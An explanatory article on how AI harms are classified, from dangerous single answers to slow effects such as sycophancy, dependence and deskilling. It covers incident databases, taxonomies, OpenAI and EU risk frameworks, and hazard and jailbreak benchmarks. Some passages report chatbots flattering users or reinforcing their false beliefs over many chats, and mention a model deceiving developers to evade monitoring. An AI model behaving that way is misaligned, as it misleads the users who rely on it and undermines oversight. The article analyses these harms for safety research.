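# Kinds of AI harm, from directly dangerous answers to subtle and long-term effects

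## What counts as a harm, and how harms are sorted

An AI harm is a setback that an artificial intelligence system causes, or helps to cause, to the interests of a person, a group or a society. For example, a chatbot can give a stranger working instructions for making a poison. It can also agree with a user for months that his family is against him, without writing a single sentence that a moderator would remove. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such harms, first focused on dangerous answers. Supporters of the trajectory neglect thesis argue that the field still overlooks harms that build up over many interactions.

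### Hazard, harm and risk

A man who takes tablets for high blood pressure might see a run of good readings and ask a chatbot whether he can stop taking the tablets. If the chatbot says he can, that is bad advice, because the tablets are keeping his blood pressure normal.

A hazard is a property of a system or an output that could cause harm. In this case, it is the chatbot's tendency to give that answer, which exists even if nobody asks the question. A harm is a setback that has actually occurred, in this case the stroke the man suffers some months after he stops. If his pharmacist talks him out of stopping, the hazard still exists but has caused him no harm.

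Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and it depends on much more than the chatbot. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask the question, 2% of them get the wrong answer, 10% of those act on it, and 5% of those who act end up in hospital. That makes ten hospital admissions a year (100,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05). If pharmacists then persuade half of those who would have acted on the wrong answer not to, the risk halves but the hazard stays the same. If ten times as many people ask, expected admissions rise tenfold, even though the chatbot has not changed.

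Not all researchers use these terms as defined above, and the differences matter when counting harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, define harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests", which is close to the definition above. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "hazard" for an event or activity that could cause harm, whereas the definition above treats a hazard as a property.

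Incident databases are public collections of cases in which AI did damage or nearly did. Suppose again that the pharmacist steps in. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", so the man's close call could qualify. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would file it as a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under the European Union's AI Act it would not be a "serious incident", because the Act requires that harm has occurred. By contrast, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's law SB 53 does not always require harm: a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, counts as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody gets hurt.

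*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards for the OECD monitor. The gap comes partly from their different definitions and partly from method, since the OECD monitor gathers its entries automatically, while people review those of the AI Incident Database by hand. A count of AI incidents means little without the definition used to produce it.

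A person can be harmed without noticing, which matters a great deal for the slower kinds of harm. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines emotional harm to include damage to a person's wellbeing or emotional autonomy, whether or not the person recognises it as damage. That seems right, since a man whose accountant steals from him has suffered a loss even before he discovers the theft. But such harms are hard to establish, because the usual evidence is a complaint from the person harmed, and that may never come.

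### The systems and the tests

Most of the harms discussed here involve language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and writes by making these predictions one after another. A chatbot is a language model with a chat window and some other software around it.

After this first stage, a model continues text largely regardless of whether the continuation helps anyone, so developers train it further. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers use these choices to train a second model, called the preference model, to predict how highly people would rate any given answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. The raters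 judge an answer when they read it, and normally nobody checks months later what happened to the person who followed it.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, such as running programs, sending messages or editing files. Unlike a chatbot's mistakes, an agent's can take effect without a person reading them first.

Testers check all these systems in two main ways. A single-turn test scores one answer to one prompt. For example, the tester asks for a bomb recipe and records whether the model refuses. A multi-turn test scores a whole conversation, often with a script or another model playing the user. It can reveal failures that a single-turn test cannot, such as a model that refuses at first but gives in at the tenth request. Neither test alone measures what happens to a real person after the conversation ends.

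### What the main classifications sort by

The many lists of AI harms overlap heavily and differ mainly in their sorting criteria.

An early and influential list came from a group mostly at the AI company DeepMind. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted by subject. They described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
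- information hazards, such as a model that leaks private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from human–computer interaction, such as trusting a system too much because it seems human
- automation, access and environmental harms

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and left aside anything that depended on capabilities several years off. Their list has still aged better than one might expect. It includes bad medical advice, under misinformation, and users' reliance on machines that seem human. They also warned that they had probably missed risks "that depend, for their visibility, on the passage of time". Because the list is sorted by subject, it can include both a slur and a slow loss of trust in public information without marking one as quick and the other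 as slow.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) set out to organize existing lists of AI risks. Their group, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 74 classifications, 43 from an initial review and 31 that experts suggested later, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. The collection keeps growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories in a single revision.

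The group sorted the risks twice, first by cause and then by domain. The sorting by cause has three parts. *Entity* is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. *Intent* is whether the bad result is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the risk arises before or after the system is deployed, or put into use. The sorting by domain has seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human–computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the failures and limitations of AI systems.

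Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could code by cause, 42% are attributed to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the rest unclear or due to both. Intentional and unintentional causes account for 35% each. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. These figures depend on which risks people chose to list in 74 documents, and the group says it did not capture how likely or severe any risk is, or how risks interact. It has also not yet tested whether outsiders would classify a new risk the same way. Most of the lists are partial. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

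Under this scheme, the case of the man with the tablets would be classified by entity as AI, by intent as unintentional, and by timing as after deployment. It fits two domains, "false or misleading information" and "overreliance and unsafe use", which is allowed because domains may overlap. The entry would have no place to record the months between the answer and the stroke, because *timing* only separates before release from after release. An insult in a chatbot's first reply and a skill that declines over five years therefore get the same timing label.

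*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) does take time into account, but it follows the model's life rather than the user's. It reviews 200 papers and sorts harms by the stage at which they arise. Pre-deployment harms come from gathering data, using energy and underpaying the workers who label examples. Next come harms from direct output, harms from misuse, societal and systemic harms, and finally "downstream" harms, which arise when people build the model into schools, professions or high-stakes decisions. The order is only loosely chronological, since misuse and direct output happen over the same period, but it is useful because readers can see who could act at each stage. For example, a developer can pay labellers better, and a hospital can decide what it lets a model do. The case of the man with the tablets is hard to place because it falls between direct output, which includes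 problems of quality and reliability, and downstream high-stakes decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report* has a different sort of authority because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories. Malicious use covers deliberate harm through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions occur when a system fails or slips out of control. Systemic risks follow from wide adoption, even when no one intends harm and every system works properly, and the report covers two of them, disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy. The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 edition. It covers only risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and drops bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. These were left out to limit the report's scope,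 which doesn't imply that they are unimportant.

This division by mechanism is sensible, but it groups some dissimilar harms together. The discussion of autonomy covers the small share of companion chatbot users who show signs of growing loneliness. That harm affects one person at a time, often at home, yet it shares a heading with changes in national employment. Both develop slowly and can happen without anyone acting maliciously or a system malfunctioning.

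Only Ifländer and colleagues make the user's time a main axis. Their subject is limited to emotional harm, and the paper offers concepts and arguments, with no new experiment. Within that limit they propose three tiers:

- **Single-turn harm** comes from one wrongful output, such as a reply that pushes a person in crisis further into it. Present safety frameworks mostly cover this tier, in their view.
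- **Multi-turn harm** comes from prolonged exposure, where a checker might find no single output to flag. Their starkest example concerns a recommendation algorithm and no chatbot: it showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide.
- **Long-term harm** changes the person's outlook. The user's expectations of other people, emotional judgements and opinions shift, and the user does not notice.

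The boundary between the second and third tiers is less firm than it appears from their labels. Duration alone cannot separate them, because scrolling through twenty thousand posts also takes a long time, and the paper's summary table merges the two tiers into one column. The third tier is better distinguished by what changes in the person. Someone who has spent a month with upsetting material may feel dreadful and know it, but someone who has come to find ordinary friends tiresome after a year with an endlessly patient chatbot may think he has learned something about them, without recognizing that he has changed.

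### What the records of real incidents leave out

Li and colleagues studied harms that have actually occurred from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video. They collected 499 incidents from two public databases and recorded who suffered in each, what the harm was, and which failure led to it. Two researchers coded the cases and settled their disagreements by discussion.

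Malicious use was recorded as a cause 198 times, compared with 56 for the model's own fabrications. Much of it involved deepfakes, including impersonations of executives, invented statements by politicians, and pornographic images made without the subjects' knowledge. Most incidents hurt someone who had not been using the system. But an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, which covered AI of every type, found that most of the harm fell on the system's users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself.

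The databases bias Li and colleagues' finding that users mostly escape harm. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one adds that it should be "sudden". Li and colleagues acknowledge that harms that accumulate, such as weakened critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, are therefore unlikely to be recorded. These harms fall mainly on users and are the ones users are most likely to suffer. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the balance could shift.

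When a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered, the coders assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. Nobody could tell whether this was the wrong decision for the dog, so the coders treated it as wrong. Some entries in the data set are therefore only possible harms, although the study's title refers to existing risks. The rule is reasonable for exploring *kinds* of failure, but it is a weakness when estimating how often harm occurs.

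Other researchers find the same gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, calls for linking repeated incidents over time so that cumulative and developmental harms become visible. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases contain only what the press reports or someone volunteers, mostly in little detail. It gives the example of two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A record with little detail could list both as a collision with injuries.

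Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count incidents when the same failure recurs or when one model's harm spreads thinly over many people, which nobody has settled. They add that companies may be unable to detect diffuse effects at all, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. Those reports may never come if, as has been claimed, people often don't notice the long-term emotional harm they suffer. Journalists also have no event to report. The absence of recorded incidents is therefore very weak evidence that slow harms aren't happening, and no evidence that they are. Claims about them have to rest on studies that follow people over time.

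### Four questions that tell the kinds apart

Subject, cause, stage and mechanism each leave some of the differences between quick and slow harms unmarked. Four plain questions bring them out.

Harms can be sorted by whether a reader can see them in a single output. An expert can point to the dangerous paragraph in instructions for a weapon, but if a chatbot has slowly replaced a friendship, no single paragraph shows the harm. A single-turn test can find only harms that are visible in one output.

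Harms differ in how long they take to appear. An insult hurts as soon as it is read, but a junior programmer who lets a model fix every bug may not discover what she never learned until two years later, when the model is unavailable. A finding of "no effect" is therefore informative only if the study ran long enough for the harm to appear.

Harms can be sorted by whether they depend on a person's later choice. If a model reveals someone's home address, that person loses privacy at once. By contrast, Li and colleagues describe court cases in which lawyers or litigants filed material that a model had made up. The harm required both the model's fabrication and the user's decision to file it unchecked. Such a choice can be malicious, careless or reasonable, which affects who bears the blame and where a safeguard would help.

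Harms can be sorted by whether they fall on one user, a third party or a population. Users can stop using a product, but the subject of a deepfake can't escape the harm that way. Ifländer and colleagues argue that harm to a group or a society differs in kind from the sum of harms to its members. At this scale, people also distinguish decisive existential risk, which comes from one catastrophic event, from accumulative existential risk, which comes from a long erosion.

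The table applies the questions to one case of each main kind of harm. The court filing comes from the incident records, and Bengio and colleagues report the fall in demand for new writers as an early sign. The other cases are illustrations.

| Kind of harm | Case | Visible in one output? | Time to appear | Needs a later choice? | Falls on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly dangerous output | Usable instructions for a weapon | Yes | As soon as someone uses them | Yes, usually a malicious one | Third parties, perhaps a population |
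| Indirect harm | A fine resignation letter for a user with no savings | No | Weeks | Yes | The user and dependants |
| Misleading output | Invented precedents in a court filing | Yes, to a reader who checks | Days or weeks | Yes, to file unchecked | The user, the client, the court |
| Sycophancy and false belief | Months of agreement that a brother is plotting | Rarely | Weeks or months | Not for the belief, but for acting on it | The user and the brother |
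| Emotional dependence | Nightly talks that crowd out friends | No | Months | Many small ones | The user and the friends |
| Deskilling | A programmer who never learns to find bugs | No | Months or years | Many small ones | The user, later an employer |
| Harmful agent actions | Forty routine steps that end in lost files | Often only in the full log | Minutes or hours | Often none | The user or third parties |
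| Society-wide harm | Fewer openings for new writers | No | Years | Yes, by many employers | A population |

The rows are less separate than they look, as the case of the man with the tablets shows when followed over several months. In January the chatbot tells him he can stop taking them. In February he reports a slightly higher reading but says he feels fine, and it replies that some variation is normal. In April he mentions headaches and gets advice about sleep, and in June he has the stroke.

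A doctor who read only January's answer would spot the error, but one who read only February's might let it pass, because some variation is normal. April's advice about sleep may be good. So the harm is visible in one output and also spread over a sequence. It took five months, and it depended on the man choosing to stop and then failing, day after day, to see anyone about it. It fell on him alone, unless the same model gave the same answer to thousands of others. In that case, there is a small rise in strokes across a population and probably no record that connects them.

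The chatbot's January answer counts as misleading output. If it played down the man's February reading because he hoped to hear that, it was also being sycophantic, and by April he is relying on it instead of a doctor. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. Suppose that in March the developer finds the January mistake with a single-turn test and corrects it. The next person to ask gets the right answer, but this man doesn't ask again because he has already stopped the tablets. When he returns in April, he mentions only his headaches. To help him, the model would have to connect the headaches with something he said in January, and only a test that covers the whole exchange would show whether it does.

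## Why attention widened from dangerous answers to slower harms

### What developers and regulators test for

Between 2021 and 2023, developers mostly tested language models one answer at a time. In a toxicity test, the tester had the model finish a sentence and used a second program to score how offensive the result was. In a refusal test, the tester sent a list of forbidden requests and counted how many the model declined. Both tests were inexpensive, and developers could repeat them on the next model and compare scores. They also matched the concerns of the time. Weidinger and colleagues began their 2021 list of risks with discrimination and toxic language.

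OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework sets rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards, so it covers what a model could help someone do more than what it answers. In the first version, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy, and graded each from "low" to "critical". Persuasion was unusual because a model can change someone's mind over many messages without writing a sentence that a refusal test would catch.

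On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped it. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
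- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria. Persuasion did not, and OpenAI added that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would deal with persuasion by other means, including its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

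OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The last criterion makes it hard for slow harms in general to qualify. A harm that builds over months counts only if nobody can feasibly undo it, and someone can usually argue that a false belief or a bad habit is reversible. The severity criterion also excludes a small setback to each of fifty million users, unless someone can put a very large dollar figure on the total. This matters because OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "high" level in a tracked category until it judges the safeguards sufficient, and it set no such condition for persuasion.

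Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its "research categories", the capabilities it wants to study further before deciding whether to track them. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the framework's first version that other companies' frameworks lacked.

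Three months later, on 10 July 2025, the European AI Office took the opposite approach when it published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The Code is voluntary, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *EU AI Act* (2025), and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (2025) covers "systemic risks", which are specific to the most capable models, can spread widely and can significantly affect the European market.

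Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks. Three are attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, large-scale cyberattacks, and people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether aimed at the public or at a few people who make important decisions. The Code specifically mentions influence "through multi-turn interactions" and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

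The Code's manipulation category covers strategic distortion, so it leaves out some slow harms, such as a chatbot making one user lonelier as a side effect of being pleasant. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code gives public mental health as an example. If a signatory learns that its model contributed to serious harm to someone's mental health, it has 15 days to report the case, including the start and end dates and the chain of events. Signatories are still working out how to apply the manipulation category. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where they discussed how to identify relevant scenarios.

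Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four risks as the Code. So after taking persuasion off one list of risks, OpenAI put manipulation on another, presumably because of the European rules. On 29 October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company said its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

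Some governments have started to regulate emotional effects directly. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* reports that China's interim measures on humanlike AI services call for preventing overdependence. Lawmakers in California and New York have advanced bills on companion chatbots. Most of these rules rely on telling users that they are talking to a machine, which is a weak safeguard because some users still perceive a chatbot as human after being told plainly that it isn't.

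### The argument for widening

The argument for testing more than single answers is that safety tests mostly judge single outputs, while some harms exist only in a trajectory, meaning a sequence of interactions and the changes in the user that accompany it. If both premises are true, passing the tests does not show that a model is safe to use every day for a year.

The first premise describes current practice, which can change. In the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticize single-session tests for giving "a low signal for delayed consequences". Multi-turn tests exist, including some for emotional reliance, but Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a test can contain several turns and still label only the final answer. Such a test shows whether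 the model gives in under pressure, but not how the conversation affected the person.

Li, Jiang and Liu describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and avoids prohibited content, so a reviewer who saw only that reply might well approve it. Over several sessions, though, the assistant keeps endorsing the same account and adapts to the explanations the user accepts.

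Li, Jiang and Liu say that this is a scenario, not evidence that every system behaves this way. They cite one relevant experiment, in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that three weeks of repeated interaction with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. This gives some support to the second premise, but the experiment covered only one population and a few styles of reply.

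A test that can't detect a harm gives the same result whether or not the harm is present, so a good result doesn't rule the harm out. This doesn't prove that sustained use is dangerous, or that developers should spend much more on studying it. Either claim would need evidence of how common and how severe these harms are.

Li, Jiang and Liu go further, arguing that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use or deployment because safety work prioritizes vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect" and give three reasons why people overlook such harms.

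Dangerous answers drew attention first partly because their harm is easier to notice. An engineered pandemic is easy to picture, and a tester who finds a dangerous answer can send it to the team that has to fix it. When a user slowly becomes less willing to consider other views, there is no single answer to send.

Slower harms are also hard to attribute. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. Li, Jiang and Liu discuss a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (2025) that ran into this problem. The assigned chatbot conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse ones. Because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, the second finding can't show that extra use caused the worse outcomes.

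Slower harms are also harder to measure. A refusal test has an obvious target, but researchers studying users must decide which outcome to follow, for how long, against what baseline, and how big a change matters. An average can hide harm to a subgroup, but searching through subgroups can produce false findings unless the researchers design the analysis well.

Li, Jiang and Liu acknowledge the limits of their thesis. They claim that low visibility doesn't justify giving accumulative risks low priority, but they don't rank these risks above catastrophic ones or assume that the two are equally severe. They also don't measure how researchers or companies divide their effort, so their claim that trajectories get too little attention rests only on their three reasons why neglect would be likely.

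Policies differ in how they treat slower harms. OpenAI's 2025 criteria make it difficult for a risk to qualify if it is hard to measure and slow to appear. The European Code, however, lists a partly gradual risk alongside nuclear weapons.

### When small effects add up

Whether many harmless-looking replies add up to harm depends on how long each one's effect lasts. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration and don't come from a study.

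Suppose a user rates, on a ten-point scale, how sure he is that a colleague dislikes him. Each reply from a chatbot adds an effect *d* of 0.05 points. Some of the earlier effect fades before the next reply, and a share ρ of it persists. The total after *n* replies, *E*ₙ, is therefore

*E*ₙ = ρ*E*ₙ₋₁ + *d* = *d*(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ)

As the replies continue, the total tends to *d*/(1 − ρ).

| Number of replies | Total effect if ρ = 0.9 | Total effect if ρ = 0.99 |
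|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 3.17 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 5.00 |

A filter that blocks any reply with an effect of 0.5 or more would pass every reply in both columns, since each adds only 0.05. This does little harm when ρ is 0.9, because the user ends up half a point surer and stays there, but with ρ at 0.99 he moves by half the scale.

A short multi-turn test wouldn't help much either. The two cases differ by a factor of six after a hundred replies, but by only 0.15 points after ten, a difference that a study of real people could easily miss.

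So the argument from accumulation depends on high persistence as well as heavy chatbot use, and researchers have to measure persistence. They can do this by stopping the exposure and testing again later. If the user is one point surer at the end of the last session and half a point surer a week afterwards, half the effect remains after a week. A study that ends with the last session can't measure this. Li, Jiang and Liu recommend follow-up beyond a session for much the same reason, but they give no measured value for persistence.

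Real effects won't be this regular. People get used to things, so the hundredth compliment may add less than the first, but trust might make later replies more persuasive. A single good reply can also undo earlier damage, which a constant *d* leaves out. In the formula, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the limit, as would halving the effect of every reply, so a safeguard could act on either. A friend who regularly offers another explanation of the colleague's behaviour might lower ρ without any change to the chatbot.

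### Training for later outcomes

In an August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues argue that if slow harms are real, the way developers train models may contribute to them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people like when they read them. This works well for code, because a person can judge fairly soon whether it runs, but less well for marriage advice, where the answer someone wants to hear is often not the one that serves them best. OpenAI has already had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

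One remedy would be to reward the model for good outcomes later on, but this runs into the credit-assignment problem. If a user exchanges forty messages with a chatbot in March, leaves his job in April and regrets it in June, it is hard to say which of the forty replies contributed to his decision. Data on such later outcomes is also rare and noisy, while ratings of single replies are plentiful, so training tends to rely on the ratings.

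Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal, each taking more effort to obtain than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or keeping sympathy separate from agreement. Researchers would still have to check that these scores predict outcomes that matter. The second uses a separate model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which gives the chatbot feedback before the outcome is known. The third compares whole conversations by their results, for example by preferring those that people regret less, and requires following up with users weeks later.

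They make a fairly limited request of developers, which is to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode and to optimize and evaluate it for long-term well-being. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

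Anderson and colleagues argue for the well-being mode but report no trial of it. The proposal's weakest point seems to be that users must opt in. Someone sliding into a delusion has little reason to switch on a coach that will question it, and the paper's own examples include people in that state. Making the mode compulsory would reach them, but it would also be paternalistic, which Anderson and colleagues want to avoid. They propose that the assistant watch for signs of drift, such as repeated requests for reassurance or lost sleep, and ask whether the user wants a different mode. But this monitoring is also part of the well-being mode, so it would help only people who had already turned it on.

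They also respond to the suggestion that developers could leave training alone and fix the problem in the product, with role menus and reminders. They think such features help, but that a model trained for immediate approval will keep undermining them. This is plausible, but only an experiment comparing the two approaches could settle it.

### Objections to the change

A sceptic can object that direct dangers have grown, so this is a bad time to shift attention from them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra neared the critical threshold for cyber capability. The company's new monitoring alone has a computing overhead of about 20%.

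Supporters of widening can reply that they want to add slower harms to the existing concerns, as the European Code does by listing manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. However, each addition uses part of a limited safety budget. Following users for six months mostly takes time and psychologists, so it competes less directly with cyber monitoring than another computing-heavy safeguard would. It still competes for managers' attention, and nobody has shown how best to divide resources between them.

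Another dispute concerns social media, which Li, Jiang and Liu use as their main guide. The evidence they cite is mixed. Brady and colleagues (2021) found that people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage later expressed more of it. This shows a feedback loop in what people post, but doesn't directly measure how angry they feel. Beyens and colleagues (2020) found that social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents and worse in others, and made little or no difference in the rest. Bail and colleagues (2018) found that exposure to opposing views, the obvious remedy for a narrow feed, can increase political polarization.

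Individual cases can be clearer, because an inquest can examine one life in detail. Molly Russell, a girl from London, died in 2017, aged 14, after harming herself. She had seen many posts about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. According to Help Net Security, a coroner ruled in 2022 that this content had contributed to her death, and found that the platforms' algorithms had shown her harmful material she had not requested. The finding shows that this kind of harm happens, but not how common it is among other users.

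A social media feed mostly selects from existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. It may remember what he said last month, and the same assistant may advise him on work, shopping and his family. Li, Jiang and Liu hypothesize that these features could connect what a user reveals more closely to what influences him next. If they are right, chatbots could have stronger effects than feeds, but the same differences make findings about social media a poorer guide to how strong. The comparison can help researchers decide what to measure, but they still need to measure chatbots' effects directly.

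The third objection is that advice is often meant to change someone's mind. If a chatbot had spent ten conversations persuading the man with high blood pressure to keep taking his tablets, it would have gradually changed his beliefs, and he would have been better off. The persistence formula applies to him too. Li, Jiang and Liu accept this, and cite findings that AI companions can reduce loneliness, at least temporarily.

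They answer that researchers must say which outcome counts as adverse, and why, before calling a change a harm. Researchers can also ask whether the user understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives and could have declined it. This approach handles the easy cases, but it is harder to apply to someone who has left a religion or a marriage after months of talking to a chatbot, since people disagree about whether that is a setback. A researcher can still check whether the chatbot hid alternatives or worked towards an undisclosed goal, without deciding whether the person chose well.

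Cost and privacy are practical obstacles to studying slow harms. Li, Jiang and Liu would match the amount of evidence to a product's purpose, so that a tool for a single task needs much less study than a permanent personal adviser. Privacy is harder to deal with. To notice that a user has become more isolated since the spring, a provider has to keep what the user wrote then and have a person or program read it. Li, Jiang and Liu want consent, limited retention and as little data as possible, but each of these restrictions makes a slow change harder to detect.

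## Directly dangerous outputs

A directly dangerous output is an answer that can by itself help someone cause serious harm. Working instructions for a weapon are the usual example. Such instructions can be polite, accurate and well organized, so a test for offensive language would miss them.

### Meaningful facilitation

OpenAI used to require its models to refuse any prompt about wrongdoing that asked for advice or instructions, or came too close to asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a newer policy based on the answer rather than the prompt. An answer is unsafe if it amounts to "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. It can do this by setting out a procedure, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data or supplying ideas. A model may still give general information, such as an overview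 of common car theft methods, but not detailed help with stealing a car.

Uplift is the difference between what a user can do with an AI's answer and what they could have done without it. Repeating a fact from the first page of search results provides almost no uplift, but working out why someone's attempt failed may provide a lot, because a search engine can't examine the attempt.

Offensive content, such as a racist joke, can hurt the people it is about, but unlike dangerous instructions, it doesn't enable readers to do anything new. A reviewer can also recognize it from the text alone. To judge whether instructions facilitate harm, a reviewer has to know whether they would work and what else was available to the person who asked.

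Dual-use requests are harder to handle because they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Suppose a woman wants to get into her late father's email account to find his insurance papers. A man who wants to read his ex-wife's messages could send the same request. If the model explains how relatives can apply to the email provider with a death certificate, it helps the woman a great deal and the man hardly at all. A guide to defeating the account's security would help them both. Since the same request can have a safe answer and a dangerous one, there is good reason to judge the answers themselves.

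A user's stated intent still matters. If someone writes that he wants to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse, even if he asks only for general information that the model would give to anyone else.

### Benchmarks that score answers

A hazard benchmark is a set of prompts with a standard for judging the answers. One of the largest is AILuminate, from the non-profit organization MLCommons. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists its 12 categories in three groups:

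- Physical hazards are child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, sex-related crimes, suicide and self-harm, and violent crimes.
- Non-physical hazards are defamation, hate, intellectual property violations, non-violent crimes and breaches of privacy.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialized advice, such as medical or financial advice without a disclaimer.

Testers send the prompts to a system and record its answers, and a group of evaluator models classifies which answers violate the standard. MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the exact prompts.

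MLCommons sets most of its grades relative to a reference, which combines the results of the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download. A system earns "Very Good" if it has fewer than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" if it has between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" if it has between one and a half and three times as many, and "Poor" if it has more than that. If the reference violates the standard in 10% of its answers, a system that does so in 4% is Very Good and one that does so in 20% is Fair. The exception is "Excellent", which a system earns if fewer than 0.1% of its answers violate the standard.

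MLCommons graded 15 named systems from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two models from the French company Mistral got Fair by themselves and Good with a filter on their output, so a system's grade depends on its filter as well as its model. These results are now mainly of historical interest. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 benchmarked models, as the programme has since grown.

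Another version of the benchmark, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, measures how well systems hold up when users try to get round their safeguards. It covers 39 unnamed systems. Under ordinary prompts, three were graded Very Good and none Excellent. Under attack, 35 got a lower grade, 29 by one step and six by two, and none was graded above Good.

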